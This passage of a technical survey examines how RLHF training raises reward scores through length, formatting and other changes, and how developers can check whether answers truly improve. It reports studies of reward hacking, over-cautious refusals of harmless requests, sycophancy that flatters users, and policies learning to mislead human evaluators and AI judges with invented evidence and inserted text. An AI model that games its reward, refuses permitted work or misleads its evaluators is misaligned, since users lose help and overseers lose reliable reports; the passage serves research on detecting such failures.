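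Longer answers can also lower the score. Fein and colleagues found that padding a correct mathematics solution made the four newer reward models they tested more likely to score it below a wrong one. If answers grew longer during training against such a reward model, length might subtract 0.1 points while the score rose by 0.5. Other changes would then have added 0.6 points, or 120% of the total gain.

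### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the length-band decomposition on newer models, although it requires no training beyond the RLHF run itself. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (June 2026) still cites Singhal and colleagues as the cleanest precedent for gains that turn out to be mostly length, and says that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. That general claim rests heavily on experiments with one 7-billion-parameter model, and even in those experiments about half of the gain on Stack did not come from length.

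Newer work offers only indirect evidence, because it reports benchmark results instead of separating out the part of the reward gain that comes from length. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 chat prompts, using one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 26.5% to 79.4%. Adjusting the final figure for length and markdown formatting lowered it by only 2.4 points, to 77.0%.

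This suggests that length explains little of the improvement. But training started from a base model, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer requests at all. A run that starts from a good fine-tuned model has less to gain in this way, so length could account for a larger share of its improvement.

In one of the chat runs by Li and colleagues, the benchmark score rose with almost no net increase in length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compared ways of limiting length during reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. Its method made answers about 30% shorter and kept 98.4% to 102.0% of the quality gain from training without length control. Other methods shortened answers by a similar amount but kept only 68.3% to 75.5% of the gain.

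If length itself had produced the gain, every method that shortened answers by 30% should have lost about the same amount of it. The difference suggests that the best method removed mostly padding, while the others also removed content or interfered with learning. An estimate of how much length contributes can therefore depend on how the experimenter shortens the answers.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a training method that improved accuracy over GRPO but also raised one model's average answer length from 1,208 to 3,275 tokens. The accuracy gain was larger in runs where length grew more, with a correlation of 0.65 over five runs of that model and 0.92 over three runs of another, though neither correlation was statistically significant. The paper acknowledges that its experiments do not identify how much of the gain came through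 longer reasoning. A baseline with answers of the same length would have helped to separate the effect of length from the method's other effects.

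## Identifying the changes behind later score gains

Separating a score gain into a part due to length and a remainder shows how large the remainder is, but not which changes produced it. Kutalev and Markoff called theirs "other changes" and did not identify them further. Identifying the changes requires reading responses, counting their features and, for the features that seem to matter most, running an experiment.

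### Finding candidate features

A developer can start with the scored responses from two checkpoints, one saved when average length levelled off and one saved much later. For each prompt, the developer pairs an early response with a late one of similar length, say within 10%. The developer then sorts the pairs by how much higher the late response scores and reads those with the largest gains first.

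Some pairs will rank highest only because the early response was unusually bad, so a change that recurs across prompts deserves more weight than a striking single case. Reading a random sample of pairs also helps, because the top-ranked pairs show which changes raised the score most but not how common those changes are.

Reading produces guesses, and counting can test them. Suppose that the share of responses with some feature rises from $p$ to $q$, and that responses with the feature score $\delta$ points higher than responses of similar length to the same prompt without it. The feature then accounts for roughly

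$$(q-p)\,\delta$$

of the gain. If bold text goes from 20% to 70% of responses and $\delta$ is 0.3 points, it accounts for 0.15 points. But responses with bold text may also be better organised, and $\delta$ includes the effect of that. Deleting the bold markers and rescoring the same responses isolates the formatting. If the score falls by only 0.05 points, the bold text itself contributed 0.025, and most of the 0.15 belongs to whatever came with it. Estimates for features that tend to occur together overlap, so they needn't add up to the total gain.

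OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real search of this kind. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Researchers compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with the rewards for outputs on the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that stood out was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and playful outputs may have scored higher for other reasons and happened to contain goblins.

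Usage data pointed to the same cause. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in its other responses. OpenAI also tracked the words through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. A feature can therefore spread to prompts where it isn't rewarded, and comparing scores on those prompts alone would not show why.

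### A fixed panel of features

Reading responses remains necessary because few checklists would have included unexpected changes like the goblins. Other changes recur often enough to be worth counting at every checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists verbosity, sycophancy, inflated politeness and formatting as typical surface features that raise scores without making a response more successful. The panel below covers some of these, along with failures from particular training runs.

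| Feature | What to measure at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Formatting | Share of responses with lists, headings, bold text or emojis, and share in the format the prompt requires |
| Expressed confidence | Share of answers without any hedge, separately for right and wrong answers |
| Agreement with the user | Share that endorse a wrong answer the user suggests, compared with the error rate when the user suggests nothing |
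| Refusals | Share of harmless requests refused, and share of harmful ones |
| Repetition | Share of five-word sequences that occur more than once in a response |
| Factual accuracy | Share of correct answers to questions with known answers |
| Results by task type | Score, length and quality for each type of task |

The panel of features is best chosen before the run, because one chosen afterwards will tend to contain whichever features happened to change. With 200 independent responses per checkpoint, if about 50% of responses have a feature, that share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 5 points, so small changes mean little. Counts should also be compared between responses of similar length, since a longer response has more room for a list or a repeated phrase.

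### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much format alone affects a judgement. They collected responses with a given format from seven language models, removed the format, and asked judges and reward models to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each format. A judge indifferent to the format would choose the formatted version about half the time.

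GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, and two reward models built on Llama-3-8B chose it in 95.5% and 98%. But GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis in 86.75% of pairs, while one of those reward models did so in only 15%. A developer therefore has to run this test on the reward model used in training, because results from another judge may be misleading.

Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a preference dataset, and the reward model they trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred response had a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the rate of choosing bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

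The researchers also used four of their reward models to train Llama-3-8B with DPO. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the policy and trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the one trained without formatted examples. This comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show whether formatting increased before or after length did.

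More formatting isn't always bad. Users of Chatbot Arena also tended to prefer responses with bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. But they compared complete responses from different models, so part of that preference may be for stronger models that also format more. There is a stronger case for calling a preference for jargon or vagueness a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested both features, but in reward models rather than a training run, so the features are worth tracking, but the result doesn't show that policies drift towards them.

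A change of format can also make a model fail a task. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. The prompts for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, required four hash marks before the final answer, while those for a harder mathematics set required a box around it. With each of three reward models, the policy learned to use the box everywhere. Its GSM8K score fell from 32% to zero because the grading program looked for the hash marks.

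On the harder set, the three policies improved from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%, so they had not lost their mathematical ability. The failure is visible only in the results by task, because the average over all benchmarks stayed at about 29 with one reward model and rose to 33 and 35 with the other two. Feng and colleagues call it "format hacking", but the policy may simply have settled on one way of answering because the reward models did not penalise it for ignoring the instruction. The paper reports scores only from before and after training.

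### Off-target and over-cautious answers

Some late changes are obvious from reading the output. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and examined responses that earned high rewards for bad reasons. One prompt asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace and defence. The policy began with "enchanting architectural mosaics", then strung together technical and aerospace terms in a way that made no sense. Another user wanted to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas. The answer described beaches, snorkelling and spas at length but never compared the prices.

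A measure of fluency would catch the first failure but not the second, where the response is fluent and on topic, and its individual statements may well be true. To catch the second, a reader or a judging model has to check whether the response did what the user requested.

Fu and colleagues measured the policy's win rate against its starting model throughout training, using another language model as the judge. In the run that produced the travel answer, the win rate began to fall after about 10,000 steps while the score kept rising. The examples aren't labeled with training steps, so the curves show when the win rate began to fall but not when either habit first appeared. In the run that produced the slides, the average answer length also more than doubled by the end, so that run is a poor example of a stage in which length has stopped changing.

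Excessive caution is another recurring change. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO, using equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In one example, a user asks how to put food out for wild deer. The starting model gives four tips. After training on an ordinary reward model, the policy refuses, warns against harming oneself or others, and then repeatedly advises the user to "reach out for help and support". A policy trained with a KL penalty still gives the tips. On the panel, the bad answer would count as both a refusal of a harmless request and repetition, whereas a length curve would show only that it was long.

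To follow such changes during training, Miao and colleagues measured how far each response lay from the starting model's responses in the internal representation of a reward model they had designed for this purpose. They used the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $s$ represents the response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses. Dividing by the covariance means that a shift counts for more in a direction in which the starting model's responses hardly vary. The researchers flagged responses so distant that fewer than about 1% of the starting model's would be expected to lie as far out.

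Under the ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also fell in the later stages. This is good evidence that something went wrong late, but the flagged responses include repetitive and off-target answers as well as over-cautious ones. Finding out when the over-caution began would require a separate count of refusals at each checkpoint.

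Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in 2022, when Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness and under-optimising for helpfulness. A policy can score well on hostile prompts by declining to answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

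The two cases are not independent, because Miao and colleagues trained their reward models on the preference data from Anthropic's work. The similar behaviour may come from that shared data, so the two cases are not enough to conclude that RLHF in general makes models over-cautious.

### Errors that are harder to notice

Reading samples works less well when training has made the mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known correct answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs. The readers saw which of two answers the model chose and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes to decide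 whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

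People approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. In the first setup, the readers' error rate was worse than chance. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

The evaluators' comments suggest what changed. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more relevant and sounded more authoritative. Its arguments also became consistent, whereas the starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its unreliability easy to notice. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, yet they often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

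The programming result comes partly from the experiment's design. Programs earned reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, with no reward model involved. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because a pilot study found that people checked programs with a few simple tests. A policy trained to pass simple tests will also pass the evaluators' simple tests. The results on passages are closer to ordinary RLHF. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward, rather than a fault in the PPO setup, caused the problem.

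The evaluators had limited time, and people with more time would presumably catch more errors. But a developer skimming a few dozen samples from each checkpoint is under similar pressure, so the panel needs questions with known answers and measures confidence separately for right and wrong answers. A rise in confidence is an improvement if it occurs only on right answers, but on wrong answers it makes errors harder to spot. Penalising length can also make a model overconfident. The study compares the models before and after training, so it doesn't show when the arguments became more persuasive.

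### Agreement with the user

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training techniques and system prompts.

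The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

This explanation fits the covariance formula, on which Shapira and colleagues based their theorem about sycophancy. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, then for any feature $g$

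$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, R) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_i).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement with the user has a covariance of −0.10 with the main signal and +0.20 with user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the weighted total is −0.04, so training reduces agreement. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +0.02, so training increases it. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and each signal might look harmless when tested alone. OpenAI likewise found that each of its changes had seemed beneficial individually.

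Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A test that suggests wrong answers to the model, like the one in the panel, measures one form of sycophancy. It might not detect a model that encourages someone's anger, because the test prompts would have to include personal conversations to do that.

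Comparing the two releases in this episode doesn't show when sycophancy rose during training, how much of the increase came from the new signal, or whether response length changed at the same time.

### Improvements at similar length

Most of the failures above come from papers that propose a remedy, which naturally use examples where the usual method goes wrong. These examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Training can also make answers more accurate without making them longer, as it did in one of the runs by Feng and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same mixture of tasks with different sources of reward. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics sets and average response length over all the benchmarks.

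| Source of reward | GSM8K | Harder mathematics set | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.5% | 49.8% | 153 |
| RLAR | 73.6% | 54.6% | 142 |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 72.0% | 43.2% | 203 |
| One Skywork reward model | 11.3% | 47.6% | 147 |

In RLAR, a language model chooses a reward for each prompt, either an existing reward model or a program that it writes to check the answer. Accuracy rose on both sets while responses became slightly shorter, so longer answers probably do not explain the gain. The chat score, however, fell from 69.0 to 67.0. The Skywork run had almost the same average length as the starting model but lost 49 points on GSM8K. Performance can therefore improve or decline sharply while average length barely changes.

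Part of the improvement may be in following instructions. With RLAR, Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 94% on GSM8K as its average response length fell from 1,064 to 986. A modern model of that size should already solve far more than a third of grade-school problems, so much of this gain probably came from putting the answer where the prompt asked for it. Users would still benefit, but not all of the gain should be described as better mathematics. Grading the answers both with and without the format requirement would separate gains in formatting from gains in mathematics.

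These rewards came partly from programs that check answers, so the runs are weaker evidence about an ordinary reward model. The runs also have no intermediate measurements. In a run that He and colleagues did track, the reward kept rising after length had settled, but a program supplied that reward too.

With learned reward models, the evidence is more mixed. Li and colleagues kept length nearly constant in their chat run, but its reward included a length term. Fu and colleagues had some success training Gemma2-2B with a method that limits how much a very high score can add to the reward. The model's answers grew by about a third, and it beat its starting model in 71% of comparisons after a correction for length. Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the unmodified score. Its win rate rose with the score, apart from brief dips, and ended at about 84%. They did not report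 answer lengths for that run, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was independent of length.

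## Checking whether a higher score means better answers

To check whether a higher score means better answers, a developer needs a standard that training does not optimise. Researchers call the training score the proxy reward and the independent standard the gold reward. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward falls.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

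Human ratings of many policies at many points in training are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the responses with both the proxy and gold models.

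The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start sooner. The formula can't hold very close to the starting model, because its slope would be infinite there. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is roughly proportional to training time.

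The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*.$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold reward peaks at 2.2 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55. If a better reward model lowered $\beta$ to 0.25, the peak would rise to 3.4 and move to $d \approx 13.5$.

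The formula also gives the gain lost by missing the peak. At $c$ times the peak distance, the gold gain is $c\,(1 - \log c)$ times its maximum. A run that stops at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak, gets 85% of the maximum gain. A run that goes to twice the peak distance gets 61%, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance the policy is no better than the starting model. When the position of the peak is uncertain, stopping too early usually loses less gain than stopping too late.

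Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. A larger policy started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With a KL penalty, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

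More recent models show the same rise and fall in the gold score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, then used those models as judges to train three policies with GRPO. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the gold score had fallen badly by the end of every run, although most policies reached the highest possible training score. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

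Both studies define quality as whatever one large model prefers. If that model favours long answers, the smaller models trained on its labels learn the same preference, and padding raises both the proxy and gold rewards. The experiments measure the proxy's errors in copying the large model, but not the large model's own errors. A human labeller's preference for length would go undetected in the same way.

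### How much improvement the comparisons can support

A reward model trained on few comparisons should be easier to over-optimise, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, the largest achievable gain in gold reward satisfies

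$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this order.

The logarithm comes from the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution, which is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ could answer the prompt at hand. Even someone who learned the full ranking of those responses could therefore gain at most about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations. The KL budget separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for a policy that has moved by $K$.

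The KL budget should therefore be close to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. More data helps only slowly, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 11%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact square root. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a statistically significant advantage over $\log M$ for the two larger proxies.

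They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so a limit of 12.6 (the logarithm of 300,000) could stop a PPO run much too soon. The formula is more useful for estimating the value of extra comparisons than for deciding when to end a particular run.

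In this theory the gain levels off at the limit, but in actual runs it falls. The ideal proxy in the proof gives an average score to any response it has no evidence about. A real reward model extrapolates and can give its highest scores to responses unlike any in its training data, including very long ones.

### Length and the four Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues interpret their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects into four kinds. Length can be involved in all four.

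The regressional effect comes from noise in the proxy. If the score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and $X$ is also normal, selecting responses whose score is one point higher raises the gold reward on average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, half of each gain in the score is real. Length adds this kind of noise when longer answers are better on average but with many exceptions, so favouring them improves answers by less than the score rises. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but never makes it fall.

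An extremal effect occurs when training moves responses outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point. They expect extremal effects to cause most of the fall in gold reward. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

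Length and quality go together only because something else produces both. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy that adds words without adding information would then score higher without giving better answers.

In the adversarial effect, responses manipulate the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but Liu, Yu and colleagues encountered it in 2026. When they trained a policy against judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose along with the training scores. An 8-billion-parameter policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which used a different model as the judge. When the researchers read the policy's answers, they found that it was declining ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judges into approving. Removing a reward for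 length would not remove the incentive to mislead judges.

These effects don't imply that the early gains, when answers lengthen, are false and the later ones real, or the reverse. Padding is worthless from the first update if length correlates with quality only because informative answers are long. But if the starting model's answers are too brief, the first hundred extra tokens may improve them, while the next hundred may not.

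Later gains are just as varied. In one of Feng and colleagues' runs, accuracy in mathematics rose as answers grew slightly shorter, while Wen and colleagues found that training made wrong answers more convincing. The gold curve can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it shows only the combined effect of all the changes. If useful changes add 0.8 points and padding subtracts 0.2, the gold reward still rises by 0.6.

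### Over-optimisation despite a length correction

If length were the main cause of over-optimisation, correcting for it should remove most of the later decline. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in their DPO experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at a range of KL budgets, with and without a length correction in the objective. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with human-written ones.

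Win rates fell at high KL divergence with both objectives. The correction changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, and may have made this decline worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one, even though its win rates were higher after adjustment for length. The policy could evidently exploit features other than length.

This result comes from one model size, one task and one correction method. DPO also has no separate reward model, so its decline may have a different cause from the decline under PPO. The researchers point out that a DPO loss can have many equally good solutions, some of which assign high probability to responses outside the training data. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a level length curve as a sign that training is safe to continue.

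### A second reward model

Developers can check whether a higher score means better answers, with little extra effort, by holding back some of the comparisons. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one, the "train" model, and scored the responses with the other, the "test" model, much as a developer uses test data to detect overfitting. The two models' scores were close until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model's average score was higher than the test model's. Large reward models were more robust than small ones.

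The gap reveals only the errors that the two models do not share. Suppose that each score is the sum of true quality $q$, a common length bonus $b$ and errors of its own:

$$r_{\text{train}} = q + b + e_1, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = q + b + e_2.$$

Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes $b$ along with $q$. If padding raises both scores by half a point, both models' scores show the same apparent improvement in the policy. Bai and colleagues warned that the two models might fail in the same ways. Random halves of one dataset have the same labellers and the same imbalance between long and short winners, so the two models very likely share a length bias.

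A growing gap is therefore strong evidence of over-optimisation, but a small gap is weak evidence of improvement. The check is more informative if the second reward model has a different base model, is trained on comparisons from another source, and has been shown not to reward length in a test with padded answers. Splitting the data need not lower the achievable gain much. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule, training on 150,000 comparisons instead of 300,000 lowers it by about 3%, though the actual loss could be larger because the fitted curves also contain a constant.

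### Human ratings of checkpoints

Asking people to compare checkpoints is a more direct test. If the reward model is calibrated, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a score gain into a prediction that people can confirm or refute. A one-point gain implies that they will prefer the later checkpoint's response about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the gain they perceive is

$$\log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41 \text{ points},$$

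or about two fifths of what the score implied. This is approximate, because score gains vary from prompt to prompt.

Bai and colleagues compared crowdworkers' ratings with the reward model's predictions and found that they did not match. Further analysis attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the reward model scoring responses unlike those it was trained on.

Five hundred independent comparisons are enough to distinguish a 60% preference from a 73% preference, but detecting a 52% preference between two neighbouring checkpoints would take about 2,500. A developer with a limited budget can learn more by having people rate a few widely spaced checkpoints, including the starting model and the one where response length levelled off.

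Raters can also share the reward model's weakness. Gao and colleagues note that labellers may choose a response that only appears to be what they want, an error that the study's gold-model design can't capture. If raters skim, a long and confident answer may win for the same reason it won in the training data. Giving raters enough time, including questions with known answers, and reporting results separately for pairs of similar length all reduce this risk.

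### Length-controlled win rates

Developers usually replace most human comparisons with a language model acting as judge. To reduce the effect of length on such a judge, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to its verdicts. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In slightly simplified notation, the regression gives the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

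$$P = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large length difference has little more effect than a large one. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the average. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

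When one version of GPT-4 was asked to be concise or verbose, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, controlling for length also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

This works less well when training has made almost every answer longer. If the model's answers exceed the baseline's by two to four standard deviations, the tanh term is between 0.96 and 1 on every instruction. The regression then can't separate a judge's preference for long answers from higher quality, since both raise the win rate by a constant amount. Dubois and colleagues also added a mild penalty on $\phi$ to prevent developers from raising their scores by cutting bad answers short, and this penalty makes the fit attribute an ambiguous effect to the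 model. A policy that has only learned to write longer answers could therefore get credit for higher quality.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short responses from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. It suggests filling any gap by asking the model for shorter or longer answers. The developer should therefore plot the length differences before trusting the corrected score.

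The correction also removes the benefit of useful content that made an answer longer, and it doesn't adjust for a preference for headings or bold text. Reporting both the ordinary and corrected win rates is more informative than reporting only one. If the ordinary rate rises by 20 points and the corrected rate by 2, most of the apparent improvement came with extra length, and someone has to read the answers to judge whether the longer ones are better.

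### Judges that share the reward model's bias

A judge and a reward model can share a length bias because both learned from people who tended to choose longer answers, or because the judge labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model. Padding then raises both the reward score and the win rate, which looks like evidence that the answers improved. Singhal and colleagues found that policies trained with a reward based only on length won about as many comparisons as policies trained on the learned reward.

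Newer judges differ, and tests of them have given different results. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, on the answer pairs in the MT-Bench benchmark. For every judge, the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. The table compares the two sets of results for the same five judges. In the middle columns, +1 means that the judge always preferred the expanded or formatted version, and −1 means that it always chose the other.

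| Judge | Expanded over original (Soumik) | Markdown over plain text (Soumik) | Correlation with length difference (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no length bias by one measure and a strong one by the other. The controlled pairs are better evidence about padding, because the MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, and the effects of the two can cancel out in a correlation. Norman and colleagues also limit their conclusion to one set of judging instructions. Soumik's test used only 50 pairs, so its small negative figures may be due to chance. When a longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five judges nearly always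 chose the complete one, so they did not simply count words.

Formatting was the larger problem for four of the five judges. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. If training has shifted from lengthening answers to adding more formatting, the win rate measured by a judge may keep rising after length has levelled off, and correcting for length will not help.

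A judge can have high overall accuracy and consistency and still have these problems. Norman and colleagues found that a judge which agreed with people on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding ties, had a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two judges were more than 95% consistent across repeated tests but strongly favoured answers based on whether they came first or second. Asking for each verdict again with the answers in reverse order exposes this bias.

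A developer can test a judge for length bias the same way as a reward model, by giving it padded answers. Using a judge from another model family also helps, but it is not a complete safeguard, since one policy misled two different judges. A person still needs to read some of the answers.

### Capability benchmarks

People's preferences about length don't affect scores on benchmarks with known answers. Kutalev and Markoff treated a decline on any of their standard benchmarks as a reason to stop.

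The final model's benchmark scores were the same as the starting model's or only slightly lower, yet assessors found its answers worse on some types of task. A stable benchmark score shows that training has not damaged the abilities the benchmark measures, but few benchmarks test whether a summary is clear or a chat response is interesting. Benchmark scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to over-optimisation. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, for example, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

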